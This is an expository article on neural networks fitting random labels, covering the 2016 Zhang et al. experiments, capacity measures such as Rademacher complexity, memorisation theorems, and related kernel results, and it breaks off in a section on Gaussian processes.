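# Training neural networks on random labels: memorisation, capacity and the adversarial initialisation

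## What random labels test: fitting, generalising and capacity

In random-label experiments, researchers take examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled with the object they show, replace the answers with random ones, and train a neural network on the result in the ordinary way. Because the new answers have nothing to do with the photographs, the network can reproduce them only by memorisation, which means fitting the examples one by one rather than through patterns they share. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that deep networks can do this. The result cast doubt on the standard explanation of why such networks do well on new data. Researchers have since used random labels to measure how much a network can store, and have used networks already fitted to random labels as the starting point for further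 training.

### Classifiers and how they train

Many of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists its ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set holds 50,000 images, 5,000 of each class, and the test set holds the other 10,000, 1,000 of each. Every image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so it can be stored as a list of 3,072 numbers. A classifier takes such a list and returns one of the ten classes. Its training accuracy is the share of training images it gets right, and its test accuracy is the same share for the test images. Chance level is 10%, because a classifier that always answers "frog" is right on 1,000 of the 10,000 test images.

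The test images have to stay out of training because a classifier could store a table of the training images with their labels, which would score 100% on those images and be useless on any others. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces what may be the first train-test split to Woody Bledsoe. Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs had mailed him scanned characters from 50 writers, and Bledsoe used 40 of the writers for training and 10 for testing. The book also explains that popular test sets are used for tens of thousands of evaluations, and that researchers who keep choosing models by test score end up fitting the test set too. This matters little with random labels, where the relevant differences are tens of percentage points.

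A classifier's true risk is the probability that it misclassifies a new example, and the test error estimates this. The generalisation gap is the difference between test error and training error. A classifier with 100% training accuracy and 86% test accuracy has a gap of 14 points. One that has fitted random labels perfectly has a gap of about 90 points on CIFAR-10, since memorising those labels doesn't help it classify new images.

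A neural network is a classifier built from a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in those steps. The architecture (the arrangement of the steps) stays fixed, and each setting of the weights gives a different function. One of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for every training image. Training begins from some setting of the weights, the initialisation, which is ordinarily a set of small random numbers. It then lowers the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the wrong class or gives the right one with little confidence. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes one step of it as

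$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(w_t, z_{i_t})$$

Here $w_t$ is all the weights at step $t$, $z_{i_t}$ is a training example, the gradient $\nabla \ell$ gives the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest, and $\eta_t$ is the step size. In practice each step averages the gradient over a small batch of examples. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs.

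A global minimum is a setting of the weights that makes the training loss as low as possible. A network with far more weights than examples typically has many global minima, which can give different predictions on images outside the training set. A bad global minimum fits the training data perfectly but generalises poorly. The minimum that SGD reaches depends partly on the initialisation, so an unusual starting point can affect how well the network generalises.

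Regularisation is anything that steers training towards some solutions over others. Researchers add explicit regularisation on purpose. Weight decay, or $\ell_2$ regularisation, discourages large weights by adding the penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss. Dropout zeroes random parts of a layer's output during training, and data augmentation gives the network altered copies of the images, such as random crops. Implicit regularisation comes from the training algorithm itself. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for linear models with more weights than examples, SGD finds the smallest-norm solution that fits the data, even without an explicit penalty on the norm.

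### The randomisation test

The idea behind random labels comes from statistics, and the best-known example is Ronald Fisher's experiment with a lady tasting tea. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea and differences between permutation tests* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) re-examines this experiment. The hypothesis is that the lady cannot tell whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four of each kind, serves them in random order, and asks her to name the four with milk first. There are 70 possible orders. If she cannot tell the difference, her chance of naming all four correctly is 1 in 70, or 1.4%, however she guesses, because the experimenter chose the order at random. Her chance of getting at least three right is 17 in 70, about 24%, so three right answers would be only weak evidence that she can tell.

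Hemerik and Goeman reserve the name "randomisation test" for cases like this one, where the experimenter did the randomising. A permutation test starts from samples that already exist. To compare the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen, for example, a statistician repeatedly shuffles the 200 measurements between the two groups and counts how often the difference in means is at least as large as the real one. Ojala and Garriga (2010) studied a test of this kind for classifiers, already common in computational biology, that shuffles the labels to find out how a classifier would perform if the data had no class structure. If the classifier does about as well on shuffled labels as on the real ones, its score is no evidence that it has found any such structure.

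Zhang and colleagues broke the same link, but they looked at what happened during training instead of calculating a p-value. They trained an architecture once on the true labels and once on a copy of the data with random labels, keeping the images, network size, step sizes and optimiser the same. Someone might explain a network's good test accuracy by its architecture or its weight-decay setting. Both runs share those features, yet good test accuracy is impossible in the random-label run. If the network still fits the random labels, features common to both runs cannot be the whole explanation. This argument does not rule out explanations based on the weights at the end of training, since those differ between the runs.

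Labels can be randomised in several ways, which remove slightly different information. Redrawing the labels gives each image one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with equal probability. About 5,000 images then keep their true label by chance, and the class sizes vary around 5,000 with a standard deviation of 67. Permuting the labels shuffles the existing ones among the images, so each class keeps exactly 5,000. The choice hardly matters on CIFAR-10, but it does matter on a dataset where one class is much more common than the rest. Shuffling preserves the class frequencies, so a classifier can beat uniform guessing by always predicting the most common class.

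Partial label corruption replaces each label, with probability $p$, by a random class. With ten classes, a replacement is correct one time in ten, so the expected share of true labels is $1 - 0.9p$. At $p = 0.5$ that is 55%, and the true class is still by far the most common label for images of that class. Raising $p$ from 0 to 1 therefore changes the task gradually from an ordinary learning problem to pure memorisation.

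In each case the labels are drawn once, before training, and then stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues say the network can fit them only because each image keeps the same arbitrary label in every epoch. If the labels were redrawn each epoch, the network would have nothing to memorise.

### Capacity and the classical guarantee

Capacity is how large and how arbitrary a set of input-label pairs a model class can fit. A model class is the set of all classifiers that an architecture can produce under any setting of its weights, so capacity is not a property of any one trained network. In classical learning theory, a 1971 theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis connects capacity to generalisation. As *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) states it, a class has finite capacity if and only if a large enough sample makes training error a good guide to true risk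 for every classifier in the class at once, with high probability and whatever the source of the data. Classes with lower capacity need fewer examples for this.

A small example shows why a class that can fit anything gets no such guarantee. With four images and two possible labels, there are 16 ways to label the images. Suppose the class contains a classifier for each, and the learner sees the labels of three images. Exactly two of the 16 labellings match what it saw, and they disagree about the fourth image. The learner therefore has no information about the fourth label, and the same holds with 50,000 images seen and one unseen. The theory is not much more helpful for real networks. Zhao derives a bound for networks with on-off units in which capacity can grow slightly faster than the number of weights, so the guarantee only becomes informative once there are at least about as many examples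 as weights.

Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the theorem covers the worst possible source of data, so a very flexible class may still do well on sources that suit it, even without a guarantee.

Random labels test a network's effective capacity, meaning what it can fit under a given training procedure. If a network reaches zero training error on them, SGD is not limited to a small, simple part of what the network can express. Such a limit could have saved the classical account, but it would also keep the gap between training and test error small. Since test error on random labels is 90%, training error would have to be high as well. It is still possible that SGD reaches complicated solutions only when the labels force it to.

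### Rademacher complexity

One classical measure of capacity has random labels built into its definition. Rademacher complexity applies to two-class problems with labels $+1$ and $-1$, and the definition that Zhang and colleagues use amounts to this:

$$R(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{\sigma} \; \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

The inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are fixed. A fair coin toss for each one gives a sign $\sigma_i$, so all $2^n$ sign patterns are equally likely. For each pattern $\sigma$, the maximum is the score of the classifier $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ that agrees with it best. The sum in front, divided by $2^n$, averages these best scores over all patterns. A classifier that matches every sign scores 1, and one that matches half of them scores 0.

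An example with two inputs has four possible sign patterns, all equally likely. Let one class contain all four possible classifiers, and let a second contain only the classifier that always outputs $+1$ and the one that always outputs $-1$.

| Signs for $x_1$, $x_2$ | Best score, all four classifiers | Best score, two constant classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| $+1, +1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $+1, -1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $-1, +1$ | 1 | 0 |
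| $-1, -1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1/2 |

On the mixed patterns, each constant classifier gets one sign right and one wrong, so it scores $\frac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0$. The complexity of the small class is therefore 1/2. It falls roughly as $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ as the number of inputs $n$ grows, and is about 0.0036 at 50,000 inputs. A class that can fit every pattern has complexity 1 for any number of inputs.

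Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, used the measure to bound true risk. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every classifier in the class has a true risk of at most its training error, plus the Rademacher complexity averaged over samples, plus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$. Their definition of the complexity has an extra factor of 2 and an absolute value, but their bound reduces to this form for classes that contain the opposite of each of their members, as these two do. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound for the two constant classifiers is training error plus 0.9 percentage points. For a class that fits everything, it is training error plus more than 100 points, which holds for any classifier because error can't exceed 100%.

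Bartlett and Mendelson also showed that one random draw of the signs gives a good estimate of the complexity. For 50,000 inputs, their inequality puts the chance of an error of 0.05 or more below one in a million. Computing the estimate requires finding the classifier that best fits those signs, which is hard. Training a network on random labels is a practical way to search for it. A network that matches every sign shows that the complexity is close to 1. Failure to match them would be much weaker evidence of low complexity, because a better search might have succeeded.

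### How much information random labels hold

Fitting random labels also means storing a known amount of information. A label drawn uniformly from $K$ classes takes $\log_2 K$ bits, so $n$ random labels take $n \log_2 K$ bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) calculates this for CIFAR-10 as $50{,}000 \times \log_2 10$, about 166,000 bits or 21 kilobytes. This is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the images.

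True labels take far fewer bits to send, because the images help to predict them. The shortest code in the same comparison sends the true CIFAR-10 labels in 45,300 bits, including the bits that describe the model. Random labels can't be compressed this way. All $10^{50{,}000}$ labellings are equally likely, so no code can average fewer than the 166,000 bits needed to tell them apart. Permuting the true labels instead of drawing new ones keeps the class sizes equal, which saves only about 66 bits. Corrupting half the labels leaves about 121,000 bits to store on top of the true ones. A network that returns all 50,000 random labels when given the images must hold the full 166,000 bits in its weights.

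## The 2016 experiment: image classifiers fit random labels

Chiyuan Zhang of MIT worked on the experiment as an intern at Google Brain, with Samy Bengio, Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Oriol Vinyals. They were surprised that training changed very little when they gave a network random labels. They had expected visible trouble, such as a loss that stopped falling or a much longer training run. Their paper won one of the three best-paper awards at ICLR 2017, a large machine-learning conference, and drew more public comments than any other submission.

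### Six versions of the data

The team used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10 they compared six conditions:

- True labels: the original dataset.
- Partially corrupted labels: partial label corruption, with $p$ varied from 0 to 1.
- Random labels: every image gets a random class.
- Shuffled pixels: one random rearrangement of the pixel positions, the same for every training and test image.
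- Random pixels: a different random rearrangement for each image.
- Gaussian: random numbers in place of the pixels, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the original images.

The shuffled-pixel, random-pixel and Gaussian-noise tests change the images but keep the true labels. Shuffling rearranges the pixels of every image in the same way, so it loses no information, since anyone who knew the rearrangement could undo it. But it separates neighbouring pixels, and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, depend on neighbouring pixels being related. The random-pixel test rearranges each image differently, which preserves only its overall mix of colours. Gaussian noise replaces the image entirely, so its true label is as arbitrary as a random one.

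Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of network on CIFAR-10. The first was a small version of Inception, a convolutional design that runs filters of different sizes side by side. They trained it with and without batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's output using the statistics of the current batch. The second was a small convolutional network modelled on AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The third was the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which treats the image as a list of numbers and connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. The MLPs had one or three hidden layers of 512 units.

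Every CIFAR-10 run used SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over into the next. The step size began at 0.1 for Inception and 0.01 for the other networks, and was multiplied by 0.95 after each epoch. The team kept these hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) the same when they switched from true labels to random ones. For their main random-label runs, they turned off weight decay, dropout and data augmentation.

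### What happened on CIFAR-10

Every network fitted the random labels perfectly or almost perfectly.

| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels, no explicit regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 10.12% | 82.00% |
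| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

The worst of the networks, the MLP with one hidden layer, failed to fit about 330 of the 50,000 training labels. After training on random labels, test accuracy was at the level of guessing, which scores 10% on the 10,000 test images, give or take about 0.3 points.

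The three-layer MLP and the small Inception have about the same number of weights, and both memorised all 50,000 random labels. Yet on true labels Inception's test accuracy was 33 points higher (last column), so its advantage in recognising new photographs does not come from a smaller ability to memorise.

With random labels, the loss took longer to begin falling than with true labels, because at first the network's predictions had nothing to do with the labels. After several passes through the data, the loss dropped quickly and reached its minimum on the original step-size schedule. Networks began to fit random pixels and Gaussian noise sooner than real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because two photographs of frogs resemble each other more than two patches of noise do, so it is harder for a network to give the frogs different labels.

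With partially corrupted labels, the networks reached zero training error at every corruption level $p$. Inception, AlexNet and the one-layer MLP all took less than about four times as long to fit fully random labels as to fit true ones. Test error rose steadily with $p$, and for Inception it went from about 14% with true labels to 90% with fully random ones. Inception's error would have stayed near 14% if it had ignored the wrong labels, and would have been 90% throughout if it had only memorised. The intermediate values suggest that the networks learned what they could from the remaining true labels and memorised the wrong ones.

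### ImageNet, and the regularisers

Fitting random labels is a harder test on ImageNet, which has 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10 and 100 times as many classes. The team used the full-size Inception v3 and did not tune any hyperparameters for the random labels. Accuracy here is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first choice is right. Random guessing would give 0.1%.

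| Labels | Data augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | yes | yes | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| True | yes | no | no | 92.33% | 72.95% |
| True | no | no | yes | 90.60% | 67.18% |
| True | no | no | no | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Random | no | yes | yes | 91.18% | 0.09% |
| Random | no | no | yes | 87.81% | 0.12% |
| Random | no | no | no | 95.20% | 0.11% |

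Without explicit regularisation, the network fitted about 1.22 million random labels. Zhang and colleagues think some tuning would probably have raised its training accuracy to 100%. Weight decay and dropout together lowered accuracy by only four percentage points. Oddly, weight decay alone lowered it by more, but with only one figure for each setting, it is unclear whether that difference is noise.

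The regularisers didn't stop memorisation on CIFAR-10 either, with one exception. With weight decay at each network's default setting, Inception and the three-layer MLP still fitted all the random labels, and the one-layer MLP fitted 99.21% of them. AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on the random labels, although it fitted the true labels perfectly. Weight decay improved AlexNet's test accuracy on the true labels only slightly, from 76.07% to 77.36%.

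Data augmentation makes memorisation harder, because the network sees a newly altered copy of each image in every epoch and has to give all the copies the same arbitrary label. Inception still reached 99.93% training accuracy with random cropping, and 99.28% with random flips and rotations of up to 25 degrees. These runs needed more epochs and a decay factor raised from 0.95 to 0.999. The team calls this the weight decay factor, but 0.95 is their decay factor for the step size, so that is probably what they changed. At 0.95 the step size falls below 1% of its starting value within 100 epochs, while at 0.999 it is still at 90%.

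Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error". The evidence that it is not sufficient is strong, because networks trained with regularisers still memorised random labels and did no better than chance on new images.

The argument that regularisation is unnecessary for generalisation depends on what counts as generalising well. On CIFAR-10, cropping and weight decay together added about three points to Inception's test accuracy and five to AlexNet's, much less than the difference made by changing the architecture. On ImageNet, turning off all the regularisers lowered test accuracy by 18 points and widened the generalisation gap from 14 points to 40. The unregularised network was still about 600 times better than guessing, and its top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct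 class is among its first five choices) was 80.38%, against 83.6% for the 2012 winner. "Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" concludes that regularisation helps tune performance but is not the basic reason why networks generalise. That seems right as far as it goes, but a 40-point gap without regularisation is large if regularisation is only a form of tuning, and later experiments with unusual starting weights suggest that it can matter much more.

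The team also studied early stopping and batch normalisation, which may regularise a network without being meant to. Early stopping means ending training before the training error reaches its minimum. On ImageNet without regularisers, the best test accuracy during training was 63.16%, against 59.80% at the end, but the team call this only a potential gain because they used the test set to choose the stopping point. They saw no such gain on CIFAR-10. Batch normalisation raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by three to four percentage points. Their result about smallest-norm solutions in linear models was more definite, and they tested it with kernel methods.

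### Why the classical measures fail

Zhang and colleagues apply the logic of the randomisation test to three standard measures by checking whether each differs between the true-label and random-label runs.

The VC dimension of a model class is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It depends only on the class, and Rademacher complexity depends only on the class and the inputs. The two runs use the same class and inputs and differ only in their labels, so any bound on the generalisation gap that rests on either measure is the same for both. The gap is 90 points in the random-label run, so the bound must be at least 90 points for the true-label run, where Inception's actual gap is 14.

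The CIFAR-10 result doesn't directly give a Rademacher complexity, because that measure is defined for two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* reports that two-class versions of the problem behave the same way, and infers that the complexity should be close to 1. The experiment can't establish the VC dimension either, because fitting one random labelling doesn't show that a network can fit all of them. The theorem below shows that a simple network can.

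A similar conclusion follows from an argument about label noise that doesn't involve neural networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider a task in which the best possible classifier errs on a share $q$ of new examples because the labels are noisy. A classifier with zero training error then has a generalisation gap of at least $q$, however much data it was trained on. If half of all CIFAR-10 labels were corrupted, including those in the test set, $q$ would be 45%. No bound covering networks that fit such data perfectly could guarantee a gap below 45 percentage points, even with billions of training images.

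Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm rather than the model class. It measures how much the loss on any example can change when one training example is replaced, taking the worst case over all datasets. If this change is always small, the generalisation gap is small too. A training procedure that fits any labelling perfectly has the worst possible uniform stability. Suppose it trains two networks on datasets that are identical except that one picture is labelled "frog" in the first and "ship" in the second. The first network outputs "frog" for that picture and the second outputs "ship". Counting a wrong answer as a loss of 1, the loss on the frog example goes from 0 to 1, the largest possible change. Training on true labels doesn't improve the procedure's uniform stability, because the definition takes the worst case over all datasets.

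Hardt and Recht, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, had earlier published a stability analysis of SGD with Yoram Singer. Its guarantee weakens as the number of training steps grows, and for neural networks it allowed only a few passes over the data. The random-label results explain this limit, because training is not uniformly stable after many passes. Weaker versions of stability take the data into account, but the weakest is equivalent to bounding the generalisation error directly, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it has been hard to use.

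"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" also considers guarantees based on the size of the weights. A 1998 result by Peter Bartlett bounds capacity through the weights at each unit, whatever the size of the network, but it doesn't apply to the type of unit these networks use. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues extended it to other ways of measuring weights, but the paper finds that these do not seem to explain the results either. This part of the argument is much less decisive, since the weights at the end of training differ between the runs on true and random labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues note a remark by Mikhail Belkin that guarantees based on margins, which measure how confidently the trained network classifies its data, remain possible.

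Sterkenburg and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Neyshabur's group made networks larger than they needed to be to fit the training data, and test error kept falling. The group also tried partly random labels. The 2016 experiment added fully random labels, on standard networks and on ImageNet, and a direct comparison with the classical measures.

### A network that fits any labels

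The experiments cover particular networks and particular draws of the labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved a general theorem. For any $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions and any $n$ target numbers, there is a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights that outputs exactly the right number at every point. The units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network computes

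$$c(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max\{\langle a, z\rangle - b_j,\; 0\}$$

The vector $a$ has $d$ entries, and $\langle a, z\rangle$ multiplies each coordinate of $z$ by the matching entry of $a$ and adds the results. There are also $n$ thresholds $b_j$ and $n$ output weights $w_j$, for a total of $2n + d$ parameters.

The proof begins by projecting the points onto a line, so that each point $z_i$ becomes a single number $x_i = \langle a, z_i\rangle$. Two points get the same number only if $a$ is orthogonal to the difference between them, and the vectors with that property form a hyperplane. There are finitely many pairs of points, and finitely many hyperplanes can't fill the space, so some $a$ gives every point a different number. Almost any $a$ chosen at random will do.

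Now sort the points so that $x_1 < x_2 < \dots < x_n$ and put one threshold just before each of them:

$$b_1 < x_1 < b_2 < x_2 < \dots < b_n < x_n$$

Unit $j$ is switched off for every point below its threshold. The first point switches on only unit 1, the second switches on units 1 and 2, and so on up to the last point, which switches on all of them. The requirement that the network output the target $y_i$ at each point gives $n$ equations for the $n$ unknown output weights, and these equations form a triangle. They can be solved one at a time from the top:

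$$w_i = \frac{y_i - \sum_{j<i} w_j\,(x_i - b_j)}{x_i - b_i}$$

The denominator is never zero because each threshold lies strictly below its point. This completes the proof.

Take three points that land at 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and targets 1, $-1$ and 1. The equations are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 1.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 2.5 & 1.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \\ w_3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

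The first row gives $0.5\,w_1 = 1$, so $w_1 = 2$. The second gives $3 + 0.5\,w_2 = -1$, so $w_2 = -8$. In the third row the first two units contribute $5 - 12 = -7$, which is 8 below the target, so $0.5\,w_3 = 8$ and $w_3 = 16$.

The resulting function is correct at 1, 2 and 3 but erratic elsewhere. It equals 2 at 1.5, $-4$ at 2.5 and 11 at 4. Adding a fourth point at 4 with target $-1$ would require a weight of $-24$. When points lie close together on the line, the denominators are small and the weights can be very large. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but the evidence on whether SGD would find them comes from the experiments.

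The construction needs 103,072 weights to fit the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with the classes numbered 0 to 9 as targets, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception has. It needs so few because all $n$ hidden units share the same vector $a$. In an ordinary fully connected network each unit has its own input weights, and Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, count $(d+2)n$ connections for the same construction, or about 154 million for CIFAR-10. They show that two hidden layers of about $2\sqrt{n}$ units each are enough. For CIFAR-10 that means about 450 units per layer and 1.6 million connections, close to the size of the networks in the experiment. By their calculation, a network with hidden layers of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units could memorise a dataset the size of ImageNet. With only one hidden layer, some sets of points require about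 $n$ units, so the width in the 2016 theorem can't be reduced much.

Yun and colleagues also distinguish memorisation capacity from VC dimension. A network has a VC dimension of at least $n$ if it can fit every labelling of some set of $n$ points. Memorisation capacity, as they define it, requires this for every set of $n$ points, so it can never exceed the VC dimension. The 2016 theorem establishes this stronger property, so the two-layer network has a VC dimension of at least $n$, and the classical guarantee is not useful for a training set of that size.

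Researchers were looking for smaller memorising networks before deep learning. In 1988 Eric Baum showed that about $n/d$ on-off units can fit any two-class labelling of $n$ points in general position, meaning without special alignments. That is 17 units for a dataset with the size and dimension of CIFAR-10. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, reduced the number of weights to roughly $\sqrt{n}$ for points that keep a minimum distance from one another. Their network encodes the positions and labels of many points in a few very long numbers and uses its layers to decode them, so each weight needs roughly $\sqrt{n}$ bits. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, extend this to networks of adjustable shape, in which the square of width times depth grows roughly in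 line with $n$. They note that for arbitrary points with no minimum distance, the number of weights must grow in proportion to $n$, so the 2016 count of $2n + d$ is of the right order for that case.

Convolutional networks are harder to analyse, and Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, point out a limit that the theorem for plain networks doesn't have. A network built to give the same answer however far an image is shifted cannot fit a dataset in which an image and its shifted copy have different labels, as can happen when labels are random. This limit doesn't affect the random-cropping run, because all shifted copies of an image carry the same label there.

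### The 2021 restatement

*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) is a revised version of the paper, reprinted in *Communications of the ACM* four years after the conference. The experiments and their numbers are the same, and the changes are mostly to the framing. The revision presents the randomisation test as a general check on any proposed measure of generalisation, which a measure fails if it has the same value on the true-label run and the random-label run. It also defines effective capacity informally, and includes a limited computing budget among the things that can reduce it.

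Zhang and colleagues made some claims more modest in 2021. In 2016 they had written that their experiments ruled out all three classical measures as explanations, but the corresponding 2021 sentence refers to several standard generalisation bounds. They also dropped a sentence from the old conclusion saying that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple. They gave more prominence to the point that networks are about as easy to train on random labels as on true ones. Whatever makes training easy must therefore be different from whatever makes networks generalise.

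A new passage compares current theory with that of the 1960s. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 Perceptron, an early case of SGD, learned a linear rule by adjusting its coefficients whenever it misclassified an example. Theorists in the 1960s proved that it would generalise if some linear rule classified all the data correctly. Zhang and colleagues regard their results on linear models as a generalisation of that work, and say that nothing comparable exists for networks with many nonlinear layers.

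They also added a short survey of research since 2016. They were most pleased with the growth of careful experimental work, much of it built on their randomisation test, but did not think any of the research they surveyed had yet given a full mathematical account. Some researchers had looked for tighter guarantees, including PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on how probable the learned model is under a preference fixed before seeing the data. Others had studied the implicit regularisation of training algorithms, and others double descent, in which test error rises as a model approaches the size needed to fit its training data exactly and then falls again as the model grows further.

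By the time the article appeared, researchers had proposed many ways to count the effective number of parameters in a trained network, and had reported that several of these counts correlated with good generalisation. According to *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary printed with the article, a more extensive study found the correlation to be "pretty weak".

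## The same test on kernels and Gaussian processes, and the dispute over its meaning

Other models besides neural networks can fit random labels and still do well on true ones. In their 2016 paper, Zhang and colleagues also studied linear models, where they could work out exactly which of the many perfect fits SGD reaches. Other researchers tried random labels on kernel methods and Gaussian processes. Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University, who did some of this work, concluded that the 2016 result had never required rethinking generalisation.

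### Which exact fit SGD finds

A linear model multiplies each of an example's $d$ features by a weight and adds up the results. A matrix $X$ holds the $n$ training examples in its rows, and a list $y$ holds their labels. Weights $w$ fit the labels exactly if $Xw = y$. When there are more features than examples, and no example is a weighted sum of the others, this equation has infinitely many solutions for every $y$, so the model can fit random labels as exactly as true ones.

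SGD takes a simple step in a linear model, because the gradient of the loss on an example is a multiple of the example itself:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t e_t x_{i_t}$$

The number $e_t$ is the prediction error, which for squared loss is the prediction minus the label. If training starts from $w_0 = 0$, every step adds a multiple of some training example, so the final weights are a weighted sum of the examples, $w = X^\top \alpha$. If they also fit the labels exactly, then

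$$XX^\top \alpha = y$$

This equation has exactly one solution $\alpha$, so SGD from zero can reach only one of the infinitely many exact fits.

That fit has the smallest norm of all exact fits. Any other has the form $w + v$ with $Xv = 0$, so $v$ is perpendicular to every training example. Since $w$ is a weighted sum of training examples, $v$ is also perpendicular to $w$, and Pythagoras' theorem gives $\lVert w+v\rVert^2 = \lVert w\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2$.

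Suppose a linear model is trained on a single example, $x = (1, 2)$ with label 5. SGD can only move the weights along the direction $(1,2)$, so from $(0,0)$ it stops at $w = (1,2)$, which has norm 2.2. The weights $(5,0)$ also fit but have norm 5. If SGD starts instead from $(2,-1)$, which is at right angles to the example, it adds the same $(1,2)$ and stops at $(3,1)$, an exact fit with norm 3.2. SGD never removes the part of the starting weights that is at right angles to the data, so whether it finds the fit with the smallest norm depends on the starting point as well as on the algorithm.

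### Kernels on real images

Each entry of $XX^\top$ is the dot product of two examples. A kernel method replaces these dot products with another similarity measure $k(x, x')$, which amounts to using a linear model with many more features, often infinitely many. The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2 / 2\ell^2)$, is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for very different ones. The matrix of its values is invertible whenever the images are all different, so an exact fit exists for any labels.

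Zhang and colleagues found the exact fit by solving the system of equations directly. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, the matrix takes up 30 gigabytes, and a workstation with 24 cores solved the system in under three minutes. Test error was 1.2%, and it fell to 0.6% when they first passed the images through a bank of wavelet filters. Adding regularisation improved neither result.

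On CIFAR-10, a Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels gave a test error of 46%. First passing the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random, untrained filters reduced the error to 17%, and adding $\ell_2$ regularisation reduced it to 15%. The unregularised neural networks had similar errors, with 48% for the three-layer MLP and 14% for the small Inception. For both kernels and networks, test error depended much more on whether the model used the layout of the image than on whether it could memorise.

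The small norm doesn't explain these results by itself. Among exact fits that used the same features, those that Zhang and colleagues designed to generalise badly had much larger norms than the smallest-norm fit. But a smaller norm didn't mean better generalisation when the features changed, since wavelet filtering halved the test error on MNIST while raising the norm of the smallest-norm fit from about 220 to 390. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the norm is "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

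In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (2018), Belkin, Ma and Mandal extended the kernel experiments to six real-world and two synthetic datasets. Kernel methods that fitted the training data exactly or nearly exactly did well on test data even when many of the labels were wrong. A Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp peak where the Gaussian is rounded, easily fitted random labels. They also proved that for smooth kernels the norm of an exact fit grows almost exponentially with the number of examples. Guarantees based on the norm weaken as it grows, so they are hard to reconcile with the good test results.

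Belkin gives a more extreme case in *Fit without fear* (2021). A Laplacian kernel that fits its training labels exactly stays very close to the best possible test error, even when 80% of the labels are corrupted. With ten classes, the best possible error is then 72%, so this near-optimal classifier has a generalisation gap of at least 72 points.

### Gaussian processes and marginal likelihood

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel determines which functions are likely before any data arrive. With a Gaussian kernel, smooth functions are likely and jagged ones very unlikely, but none is impossible. The training labels then narrow the distribution to functions that agree with them.

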